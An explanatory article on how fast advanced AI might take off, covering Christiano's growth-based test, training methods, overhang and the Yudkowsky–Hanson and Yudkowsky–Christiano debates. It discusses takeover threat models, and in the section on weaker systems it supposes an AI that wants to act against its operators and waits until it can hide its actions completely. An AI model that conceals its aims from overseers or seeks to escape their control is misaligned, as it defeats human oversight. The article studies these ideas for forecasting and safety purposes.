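# Hard takeoff or gradual progress: how the argument depends on the way advanced AI is trained

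## What takeoff means and how AI systems are trained

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) with modest influence to AI far more capable than humans. Some researchers expect a hard takeoff, also called fast takeoff or "foom", in which a single system or project makes this transition in hours to months. Others expect a gradual takeoff, also called slow or soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and weaker systems have large effects on the world before the strongest ones arrive. Defenders of gradual takeoff still often expect change that would be very fast by any historical standard.

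The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people would get and whether the failures of weaker systems teach anything about stronger ones. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a language model to break its developer's rules. A developer who learns of a jailbreak today can fix it in the next version. If capability rose steeply within days, the developer might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts his view, people would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Takeoff speed could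 also matter militarily. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on the others if it gained centuries' worth of weapons technology in those six months.

The length of a takeoff is separate from "timelines", the forecasters' word for how many years remain before advanced AI exists. A takeoff can be many years away and still be short. One commenter on the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* imagines that the first AI able to transform the economy needs a training run of 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations and that superintelligence needs 10^34. Training runs that large might be a long way off, but the two systems could arrive a year apart.

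The first arguments for a hard takeoff were based on AI that improves itself, without reference to a training method. Later versions depend on how a system learns, especially whether it learns by predicting human text or by trial and error.

### Speed, continuity and locality

The word "hard" conflates the speed, continuity and locality of a takeoff. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Continuity is whether progress follows a curve that an observer could have predicted. Locality is whether progress happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

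Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, has proposed a way to measure discontinuities, which the catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reproduces. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure well above what past progress would have led people to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If the best chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program came in 500 points above the old best, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The result depends on which period of the past the observer extrapolates from. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have called the nineteenth a break in trend, while someone who saw history as a series of ever faster modes of growth might not have.

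A fast takeoff need not involve a jump. If capability doubled in a year, then in a month, then in a week, the curve would be smooth, but progress would still be fast by the end. Slow progress can also come in jumps, with long flat stretches between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk most closely associated with the hard-takeoff view, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about locality, or whether one project would pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky described a single system that quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson denied that any one project would gain such a lead. But he argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months, so his forecast is not a "slow takeoff."

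These properties are probably correlated to some degree. As the textbook chapter notes, a short takeoff gives competitors less time to catch up with the leader. But *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* argues that a smooth takeoff, despite usually being called “slow”, could well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end.

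### Measuring a takeoff

Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to get from a machine of roughly human-level intelligence to "strong" superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual powers of present humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The classes are clearly defined, but a takeoff's end points are harder to identify. AI systems surpass people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no particular day on which they reach "human level". Usage of the terms has also drifted. The textbook chapter calls a takeoff of months or years "slow", which is Bostrom's moderate class, and a hard takeoff of hours to months covers his fast class and the quicker part of his moderate one. Two people who both forecast a three-year takeoff can therefore use different names for it.

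Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic growth rather than intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be gradual because a slightly worse version of an advanced system is easier to build and would come first. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. In a slow takeoff, the same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there has been no takeoff in this sense.

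An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19% a year. At a steady 3%, doubling takes more than 23 years. The table shows two imaginary economies that each start at 100 and double in the fifth year.

| Year | Growth in economy A | Output of A | Growth in economy B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 30% | 172 | 5% | 111 |
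| 4 | 40% | 240 | 10% | 123 |
| 5 | 100% | 480 | 100% | 245 |

Economy A has multiplied by 2.40 by the end of year four, so it completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, and its takeoff is slow. Economy B has multiplied by only 1.23, so its takeoff is fast, although both economies grow at the same rate in year five. People in economy A would have lived through several years of unmistakable upheaval before then, compared with one good year in economy B. However, an economy that grew by 10, 15, 20 and 25% in its first four years would have multiplied by 1.90, just short of doubling, so its takeoff would count as fast despite four years of warning.

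*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, uses estimates of world output since prehistory to look for precedents for a fast takeoff. It reports two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, having never previously doubled in four thousand. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture, it doubled in six thousand years, with no record of an earlier doubling in twenty-four thousand. The Industrial Revolution is not one of the cases. This record is mild evidence for a slow takeoff, since the two exceptions come from the era with the poorest data, but it is also evidence that fast takeoffs can happen.

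AI output can follow a smooth exponential curve and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Suppose AI could replace human workers one for one, so that total output were human output plus AI output. A reply beneath the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, works through the case in which AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has already grown from about 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling, which makes the takeoff slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output (1.125 becomes 2.25). By then AI has added too little for the economy to have doubled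 over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The test therefore measures whether the economy shows large effects some years before the first one-year doubling, rather than continuity as such.

The reply's writer had raised his probability of a fast takeoff under the test from 30% to 40–50%, with almost all of the probability on worlds close to the boundary. He also thought it fairly likely that the takeoff would count as fast under some ways of valuing output and slow under others.

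Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, rejects the test for a more basic reason. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this may come before output changes at all. New technology affects output figures only after firms have designed products, built factories and satisfied regulators. Winning a political or military contest could take less time and fewer copies of an AI system. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but one copy might be enough to guide a political faction. Kokotajlo compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his reading world output did not visibly leave its old trend until much later. A critic answered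 that growth was already abnormal by then, at least in Britain, where population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

His own definition of a slower takeoff depends on whether, before the point of no return, there have been smaller failures to learn from, the leading systems are of different kinds and spread across many projects, alarm about AI is widespread, and the world is already changing quickly. These conditions are harder to measure than a growth rate, but they are closer to the reasons people cared about takeoff speed in the first place. They can also occur without rapid growth in output, and vice versa. Profitable weaker systems might put everyone on guard years before they show up in economic statistics, because deployment is slow. Or a government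 might build one ruinously expensive human-level system that quietly neutralises its opponents, after which the economy doubles over four years, as the growth-based definition of a slow takeoff requires.

Yudkowsky makes a starker version of the same complaint in his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep world output near its trend until a sufficiently capable AI bypasses them and the world ends abruptly. He would happily bet against a four-year doubling of output, but he objects to describing hard takeoff as a jump in annual growth from 3% to 3,000%, because in his scenario nobody would be left to record that growth.

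Capability and economic effect need separate measures, though none of this shows that output will lag behind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, uses "takeoff" for the gain in capability and "diffusion" for its spread through the economy. Capability could then rise quickly inside a laboratory while outsiders see little. Cotra prefers to watch physical technology, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would follow in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, the answer soon reaches centuries. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years. People who expect no takeoff think the pace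 would rise modestly or hold steady.

### How AI systems learn

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with many adjustable numbers. Engineers call these numbers parameters and write them together as θ. Training changes θ in small steps to raise a score. Training methods differ in the score they use and the source of their training data. Chess can illustrate all of these methods.

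Pretraining is the method behind language models. The developer collects a very large body of mostly human-made text and breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens in order and, at each place, gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training raises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

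the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens that actually came next. Among the texts are millions of chess games in ordinary notation, along with manuals and arguments about openings. If a game record continues with a knight move to which the network gave a probability of 0.6, that token contributes log 0.6, or −0.51. Raise the probability to 0.8 and the contribution improves to −0.22. Every token supplies a small correction of this kind, so the signal is dense. Pretraining needs text and computing power. It needs no board, no opponent and no notion of winning, and the objective does not favour good chess. When the game is between two beginners, the best prediction is often a blunder.

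In imitation learning, the developer chooses whom the network copies. The training data records situations and what a demonstrator did in each, such as chess positions s and the moves a that a grandmaster played. Training raises the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over these examples, where π_θ, the policy, is the network's rule for giving a probability to each move in each position. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, which can be regarded as imitation of everyone who wrote the training text, but the examples are selected differently. Developers of language models also use imitation learning when they train a pretrained model further on examples of good answers. The method is weakest in situations without demonstrations. A small error can take the program into a position that no grandmaster would have reached, where it has no example to copy and is likely to err again.

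Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with the demonstrator. The system tries actions, receives a reward and makes the rewarded actions more likely. In chess it might get 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If τ stands for a whole game and R(τ) for its reward, training raises the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)],$$

which is the average result over the games that the current policy would play. A policy that wins 30% of its games and draws 40% has an expected reward of 0.5. A common way to improve it uses the slope of J with respect to the parameters:

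$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

To apply this formula, programmers have the network play a game and then adjust it to make each of its own moves more probable, in proportion to the reward. In practice they subtract the average reward first, so that moves from worse-than-average games become less probable. Imitation learning also uses the term ∇ log π_θ, but here the moves come from the system's own play and are weighted by the reward. Nothing in the objective refers to what a human would have done, so a winning move becomes more probable even if no grandmaster has ever considered it.

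RL has that freedom, but it needs an environment to act in, a reward that reflects the real goal, and many trials. Each trial can provide little information, because a game of forty moves ends in a single number that does not show which move mattered. A system that never succeeds learns nothing. If a beginner program plays against a world champion, it loses every game, every reward is 0, and the formula gives no direction for improvement.

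Self-play avoids this difficulty by using a copy of the learning system as the opponent. The copy is never hopelessly stronger or weaker, so the games keep producing both wins and losses as the two sides improve. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned this way without any human games. The developer must supply the rules, a way to score the result and the computing power for very large numbers of games. Because a system playing a copy of itself always scores ½ on average, developers measure progress by matching the newest version against older ones. Self-play suits contests with clear rules, but it is much less obvious how it would apply to a task such as running a hospital.

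In model-based RL, the system also learns how its world works. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not the whole network, as in "language model".) For example, a chess program that hasn't been given the rules can learn from its past games to predict the next position and the reward from a position and a move. It can then plan by trying out several lines of play inside the learned model, comparing the predicted results and playing the first move of the best line. This requires a record of past situations, actions, results and rewards, plus enough computing power to plan before each action. Imagined trials can replace real ones, which are slow and expensive in a laboratory or on a road. The danger is that the planner will find and exploit errors in its model. If the learned model mistakenly allows a bishop to jump over a pawn, the best-looking plan may well use that jump.

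RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes a pretrained language model and trains it further on tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, the model might be given a chess puzzle in which White can force checkmate in two moves. It writes out its reasoning and a solution, and a chess program checks whether the solution works. Training aims to maximize the expected value of v(q, y) over the model's own answers, where q is the question, y is an answer and v is the checker, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model makes eight attempts and three are right, the average is 3/8. In a simple version, each correct attempt then gets a weight of +5/8 and each wrong one −3/8, and training makes the text of the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the attempts don't change the model. RLVR therefore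 needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, which pretraining provides. It also needs a stock of problems and a reliable checker. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions far better than, for instance, writing history. Where no checker exists, developers often train a second network to predict how people would rate an answer and use its predictions as the reward. How much the model can improve then depends on the quality of those ratings.

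### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips or published findings, that a new method could exploit at once. It could make progress jump without any AI improving itself. The textbook chapter distinguishes hardware overhang, where the world already has the computers to run many powerful systems but lacks the software, from data overhang, where the data exist but no algorithm can yet make good use of them. According to the forum post *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that a hardware overhang could lead to a hard takeoff.

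The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and running it takes about two for each token it writes. Chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could then produce about 300 billion tokens a day. If one worker's stream of thought ran at ten tokens a second, that would be the output of about 350,000 workers, all available as soon as training ended. In practice, chips are used less efficiently for running a model than for training it, so the true number would be lower, but still large.

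Whether any overhang remains when a powerful system arrives depends on how its developers built it. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might gain a great deal very quickly by reading the whole internet. In *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion from an online reading group on his book, a commenter asked why such a system would not have already read most of the internet while it was less capable. The commenter is clearly right about pretrained language models, because reading comes first in their training and people see the benefits gradually, from one model to the next. Another participant answered that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the ability to use the material would come suddenly. That reply fits a system that had learned only by trial and error in games and simulations, which could become very good at planning before it had read anything people have written.

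## The original argument for a hard takeoff and the gradualist objections

The idea that AI could improve itself and quickly surpass people dates from the first decades of computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote the version that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent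 machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

This reasoning doesn't include a timescale. If each machine took ten years to design a successor that was 1% more capable, every step would fit Good's description, but capability would take about 700 years to double. Yudkowsky made the claims about speed in a blog debate with Hanson that began in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts along with Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky predicted a jump in capability that would last weeks or hours and be confined to one AI, which could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

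### Five premises

Good's argument and Yudkowsky's additions come to five premises.

1. AI research is a cognitive task. It consists of having ideas, writing programs, designing experiments and interpreting the results, so a sufficiently capable machine could do it.
2. At some level of capability, AI does this work better than people do. This level is the threshold in the original argument.
3. Each gain makes the next one easier to get, because the improved system is also a better researcher.
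4. The returns do not run out early, so large improvements remain available well above the human level.
5. One project can keep its lead, because its gains stay inside it long enough for it to outgrow everyone else.

If all five are true, the first project whose AI passes the threshold pulls away from the rest of the world, and the result is a hard takeoff. If only the last is false, there could still be an explosion, but the whole economy would take part in it.

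Yudkowsky supported the claim that gains build on each other with a partly imagined conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the chip designers think a million times faster than people. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if they still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. Scott Alexander retells the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and adds that at such speeds other inputs would set the pace, such as the time factories need to make the chips.

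Yudkowsky used human evolution to support the claim that returns continue. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and humans later used the same brains to master chemistry and nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can yield a very large gain in ability.

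None of the five premises refers to reinforcement learning or any other training method. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but his argument doesn't depend on that guess, and he declined to guess how later machines would work. In 2008 Yudkowsky was interested in building a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite itself. Hanson thought computer emulations of human brains were slightly more likely to come first. A program, a trained network or an emulated brain could satisfy all five premises.

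The training method affects how plausible the last three premises are. A program that edits its own source code might test an edit within minutes. A deep change to a neural network may require a new training run that takes months and many chips. Gains then arrive more slowly, and competitors who can buy the same chips have time to respond. The original argument left these details open, which made it very general but gave little support for its timescale.

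### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces the dispute about speed to one formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one point. If a project puts in 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 50, the system gains two points a month.

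The effort comes partly from people and partly from the AI itself. Suppose people contribute 100 units and the AI contributes 1. Doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 101 to 102, an increase of about 1%. If the AI contributes 1,000 units, doubling that raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, and progress becomes almost twice as fast unless recalcitrance has risen too.

Hard-takeoff advocates assume that optimization power climbs steeply once AI does most of the research, and that recalcitrance stays constant or falls around the human level. Hanson's view implies that any single project has a small share of the world's optimization power and faces high recalcitrance, because better systems need many separate improvements. Christiano expects optimization power to rise earlier, as weaker AI systems, and the money they earn, speed up research before AI can do it alone. Researchers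 would also have used up many of the easy improvements by then, so recalcitrance would be higher.

The formula helps show where these disagreements lie but can't resolve them, because intelligence has no agreed unit and any rate of progress fits the formula afterwards if one chooses a suitable value for recalcitrance. Economists' growth equations later replaced both terms with quantities that people can at least try to measure, such as research labour and computing power.

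### Hanson's objection that no project keeps its lead

Hanson attacked the fifth premise. He asked readers to imagine being investors pitched by a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson argued that tools often help improve other tools, and that when a set of them starts improving unusually fast, the burst usually ends soon. By his count, only three such bursts in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

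The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team developed a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and other inventions that became standard decades later. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone and used that understanding to make his own team more productive, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where Engelbart's team had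 failed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky then discussed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson said that leads grow when earlier wins bring resources for later ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between the leaders and the rest, and Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

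Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Part of this disagreement could be tested. If AI systems can easily share what they have learned, or if a technique developed for one system works in another, a leader's gains will spread. Yudkowsky expected both kinds of sharing to be difficult. The AI systems of 2008 had such different designs that he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging knowledge, and he thought that even two copies of one design would come to store their concepts in incompatible forms. Hanson expected designs to converge as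 the field matured, as they have in most technologies.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their forecasts, gives Hanson the better record on both points. Most leading AI systems now use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with language, speech and images. Engineers routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another, and they can sometimes combine two image generators that share an architecture and training data by averaging their parameters. Hanson also did better on hardware. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the progress depended on that growth.

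Yudkowsky did better on other topics. He expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, and he dismissed Cyc, a project Hanson had thought promising, which involved typing common-sense facts into a database by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* still puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but acknowledges that other readers might weigh the topics differently.

These results are strong evidence against one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a "brain in a box in a basement" that outgrows humanity on hardware nobody has noticed. They are weaker evidence against a large company keeping a lead. Techniques spread in the years the comparison covers partly because researchers published them, and a company can stop publishing. If computing power is the scarce input, a company with far more chips than its competitors has an advantage they can't gain by learning its techniques.

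### Christiano's objection that weaker systems come first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is mainly about the threshold in the second premise. He claims that a slightly worse version comes first, and in his summary in *Arguments about fast takeoff* he adds that a somewhat worse artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would have almost as large an impact. He thought this pattern had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

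The same reasoning applies to AI research. Before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that one that helps a little. Alexander gives the example of Codex, an early AI system for writing computer code, which probably made AI researchers slightly faster. As such systems improve, each breakthrough needs less human labour. At some point it will need none, but shortly before then it might need 0.001 hours, and removing the last few seconds makes little difference. On this view AI research can stop needing human labour without a sudden acceleration, because most of the acceleration has already happened. The objection also weakens the premise that one project keeps its lead, since its competitors probably have slightly worse systems that would be almost as useful.

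Yudkowsky responded to both of Christiano's claims in September 2021. He accepted that a weaker precursor always exists in some sense, but denied that it must be nearly as useful. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, and that a system with 95% of the ability need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biological equipment of a human brain but can't build spacecraft. He also asked which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions, implying that there was none.

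The Bitcoin example is weaker than it looks, because Bitcoin had very few users in its first year and became important over several years as people improved and adopted it. Christiano expects new technologies to develop in roughly this way, even when the original idea is sudden.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about cases where a small gain in ability changes what an AI would choose to do. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions. It would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing. An AI that could hide everything might act at once. Its ability to conceal would have grown smoothly, perhaps over a few hours, but its operators would see a sudden change. Because this example assumes that the AI has hostile goals and understands its position, it shows only how a smooth gain could look abrupt, not that takeoff will be hard.

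Yudkowsky's other example was the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. A very small change in the multiplication factor, the average number of those new neutrons that go on to split another atom, can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. With a factor of 0.999, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about 1,000 in total before it dies out. With a factor of 1.001, the expected number of neutrons passes 20,000 after 10,000 generations and keeps growing. If self-improvement works this way, a "mediocre" self-improver might run out of ideas while a slightly better one never does, and the second could appear days after the first.

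Alexander was not persuaded by the comparison to a nuclear pile. A weak reaction in a pile dies out because neutrons escape or get absorbed. An AI keeps each improvement it makes, so any AI that can keep finding improvements is above the critical point in some sense. Alexander thinks the question is how long each improvement takes. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with an editable computer copy and spending a year on a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because he has used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires that getting smarter speeds up the work more than running out of easy ideas slows it down.

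That question concerns the third and fourth premises, and there is some evidence against them. Alexander notes that in many sciences a steady rate of discovery has required an exponentially growing number of researchers, so new ideas seem to get harder to find. But an AI researcher, unlike a human one, might become more intelligent with each discovery. Data from human science measure the first of Alexander's two effects, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but contain almost nothing about the second, the growing intelligence of the researcher.

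### The dispute over human evolution

Human evolution is the main precedent for a sudden gain in general ability, and Christiano admitted that it was awkward for his position. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago, and most major groups of animals appeared in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if AI research began in 1955 and followed the same proportions, the step from chimpanzee level to human level would take about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition.

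Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees. The abilities that made humans powerful, such as being good at science or technology, would have helped them little, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales shoot up from almost nothing when it finally hires salespeople, but few companies would make that mistake.

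Yudkowsky agreed that the difference between what evolution selects for and what AI developers aim for should change the shape of the curve of progress, but he denied that it made smooth progress the natural expectation. He took human evolution to show that a small addition to some designs brings a wide range of abilities at once, and he argued that AI researchers could come across such a design too.

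In the same reply, he distinguished between systems by how they were trained. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and systems like it had gained breadth by learning shallow patterns from huge amounts of data. He conceded that such systems might progress somewhat more smoothly, with partly general versions arriving before fully general ones. But he expected a different path for MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games by model-based reinforcement learning.

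Christiano's answer to the evolution argument is strong if developers are already selecting for the ability that matters. They clearly are when they train coding systems and sell them to programmers. It is less obvious that they are selecting for every ability that original AI research requires, and an ability that nobody has trained or tested could still improve suddenly once somebody does.

### The search for a bet in 2021

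Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several sessions that September trying to find a nearer event they disagreed about. Cotra joined part of the discussion, and much of the argument in that transcript concerns investment. Yudkowsky saw DeepMind's success at Go as a clear break from the past. Christiano said a large gain had been possible because so few people had invested in playing Go well. He argued that a field that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars should contain far fewer such opportunities, because somebody will already have taken them.

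Yudkowsky doubted that investors were so thorough. Shares connected with Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company, were falling sharply that week, although he had read about its problems several weeks earlier. Financial markets had also reacted late to Covid and to the American mortgage crisis. If traders who can buy and sell within seconds react this late, he saw no reason to expect companies to develop every profitable use of early AI on time. Christiano replied that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the much wider swings in shares connected with Evergrande.

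The disagreement about investment led to one about what kind of thing AI is. Christiano compared it to an industry, such as semiconductors or cars, in which thousands of contributions add up to a fairly steady trend. Yudkowsky compared it to a single innovation that either works or doesn't. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% more slowly than their successful aircraft. Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had little practical value until engineers made it much better, which was why few people had been working on aircraft, and that aviation was an industry by the time aircraft mattered.

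Nuclear weapons were harder for him to explain, and he called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky suspected that almost any invention could be made to look gradual with a suitable measure. He said that even the atomic bomb might look insignificant if measured by its effect on the outcome of the Second World War.

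They also disagreed about incomplete systems. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but has almost no commercial value. On this view, a small improvement could add a lot of value at once. Christiano thought that GPT-3's main problem was that it was still "really dumb", and that developers would fix this gradually. He proposed measuring how well AI systems can advance AI without human help, and expected this ability to rise continuously. Yudkowsky compared this to predicting global warming from the activities of *Homo erectus*.

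Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction about the next few years that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky had difficulty supplying one, because he expected AI to become different only above a level of generality that no system had reached. Until then, his theory was compatible with nearly any trend continuing. Astral Codex Ten points out that both men expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to last only until everyone suddenly died, so nothing people observed before that point would show who was right.

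The two sides also disagreed about how to measure progress. The forecaster Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from perplexity at what point a model would become useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and accused gradualists of pointing to smooth scores while the abilities that people care about jumped. Christiano offered to make gradualist forecasts of revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky chose.

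Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Gradualists could claim that this example supports their view because capability follows a perfect exponential curve, and Yudkowsky could claim the same because most people still get almost no warning.

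Three months later they did find something to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under an agreed definition of winning. Yudkowsky considered this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025. The result is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because neither man had thought it likely, and a mathematics contest does not show whether an AI that can do research will improve itself within days or years. Alexander had told his readers to move only "a little" towards Yudkowsky if it happened.

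The discussion shifted its audience somewhat toward Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test fell by about four points to 69%. In a small survey that placed Christiano's view at 1 and Yudkowsky's at 9, the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Neither side had produced much new evidence, so these changes reflect how persuasive readers found the exchange.

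### Historical jumps in technology

Christiano's confidence rests largely on the history of technology. AI Impacts used Grace's measure to search that history for discontinuities. By 2020 its researchers had examined nearly forty trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor from 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier materials.

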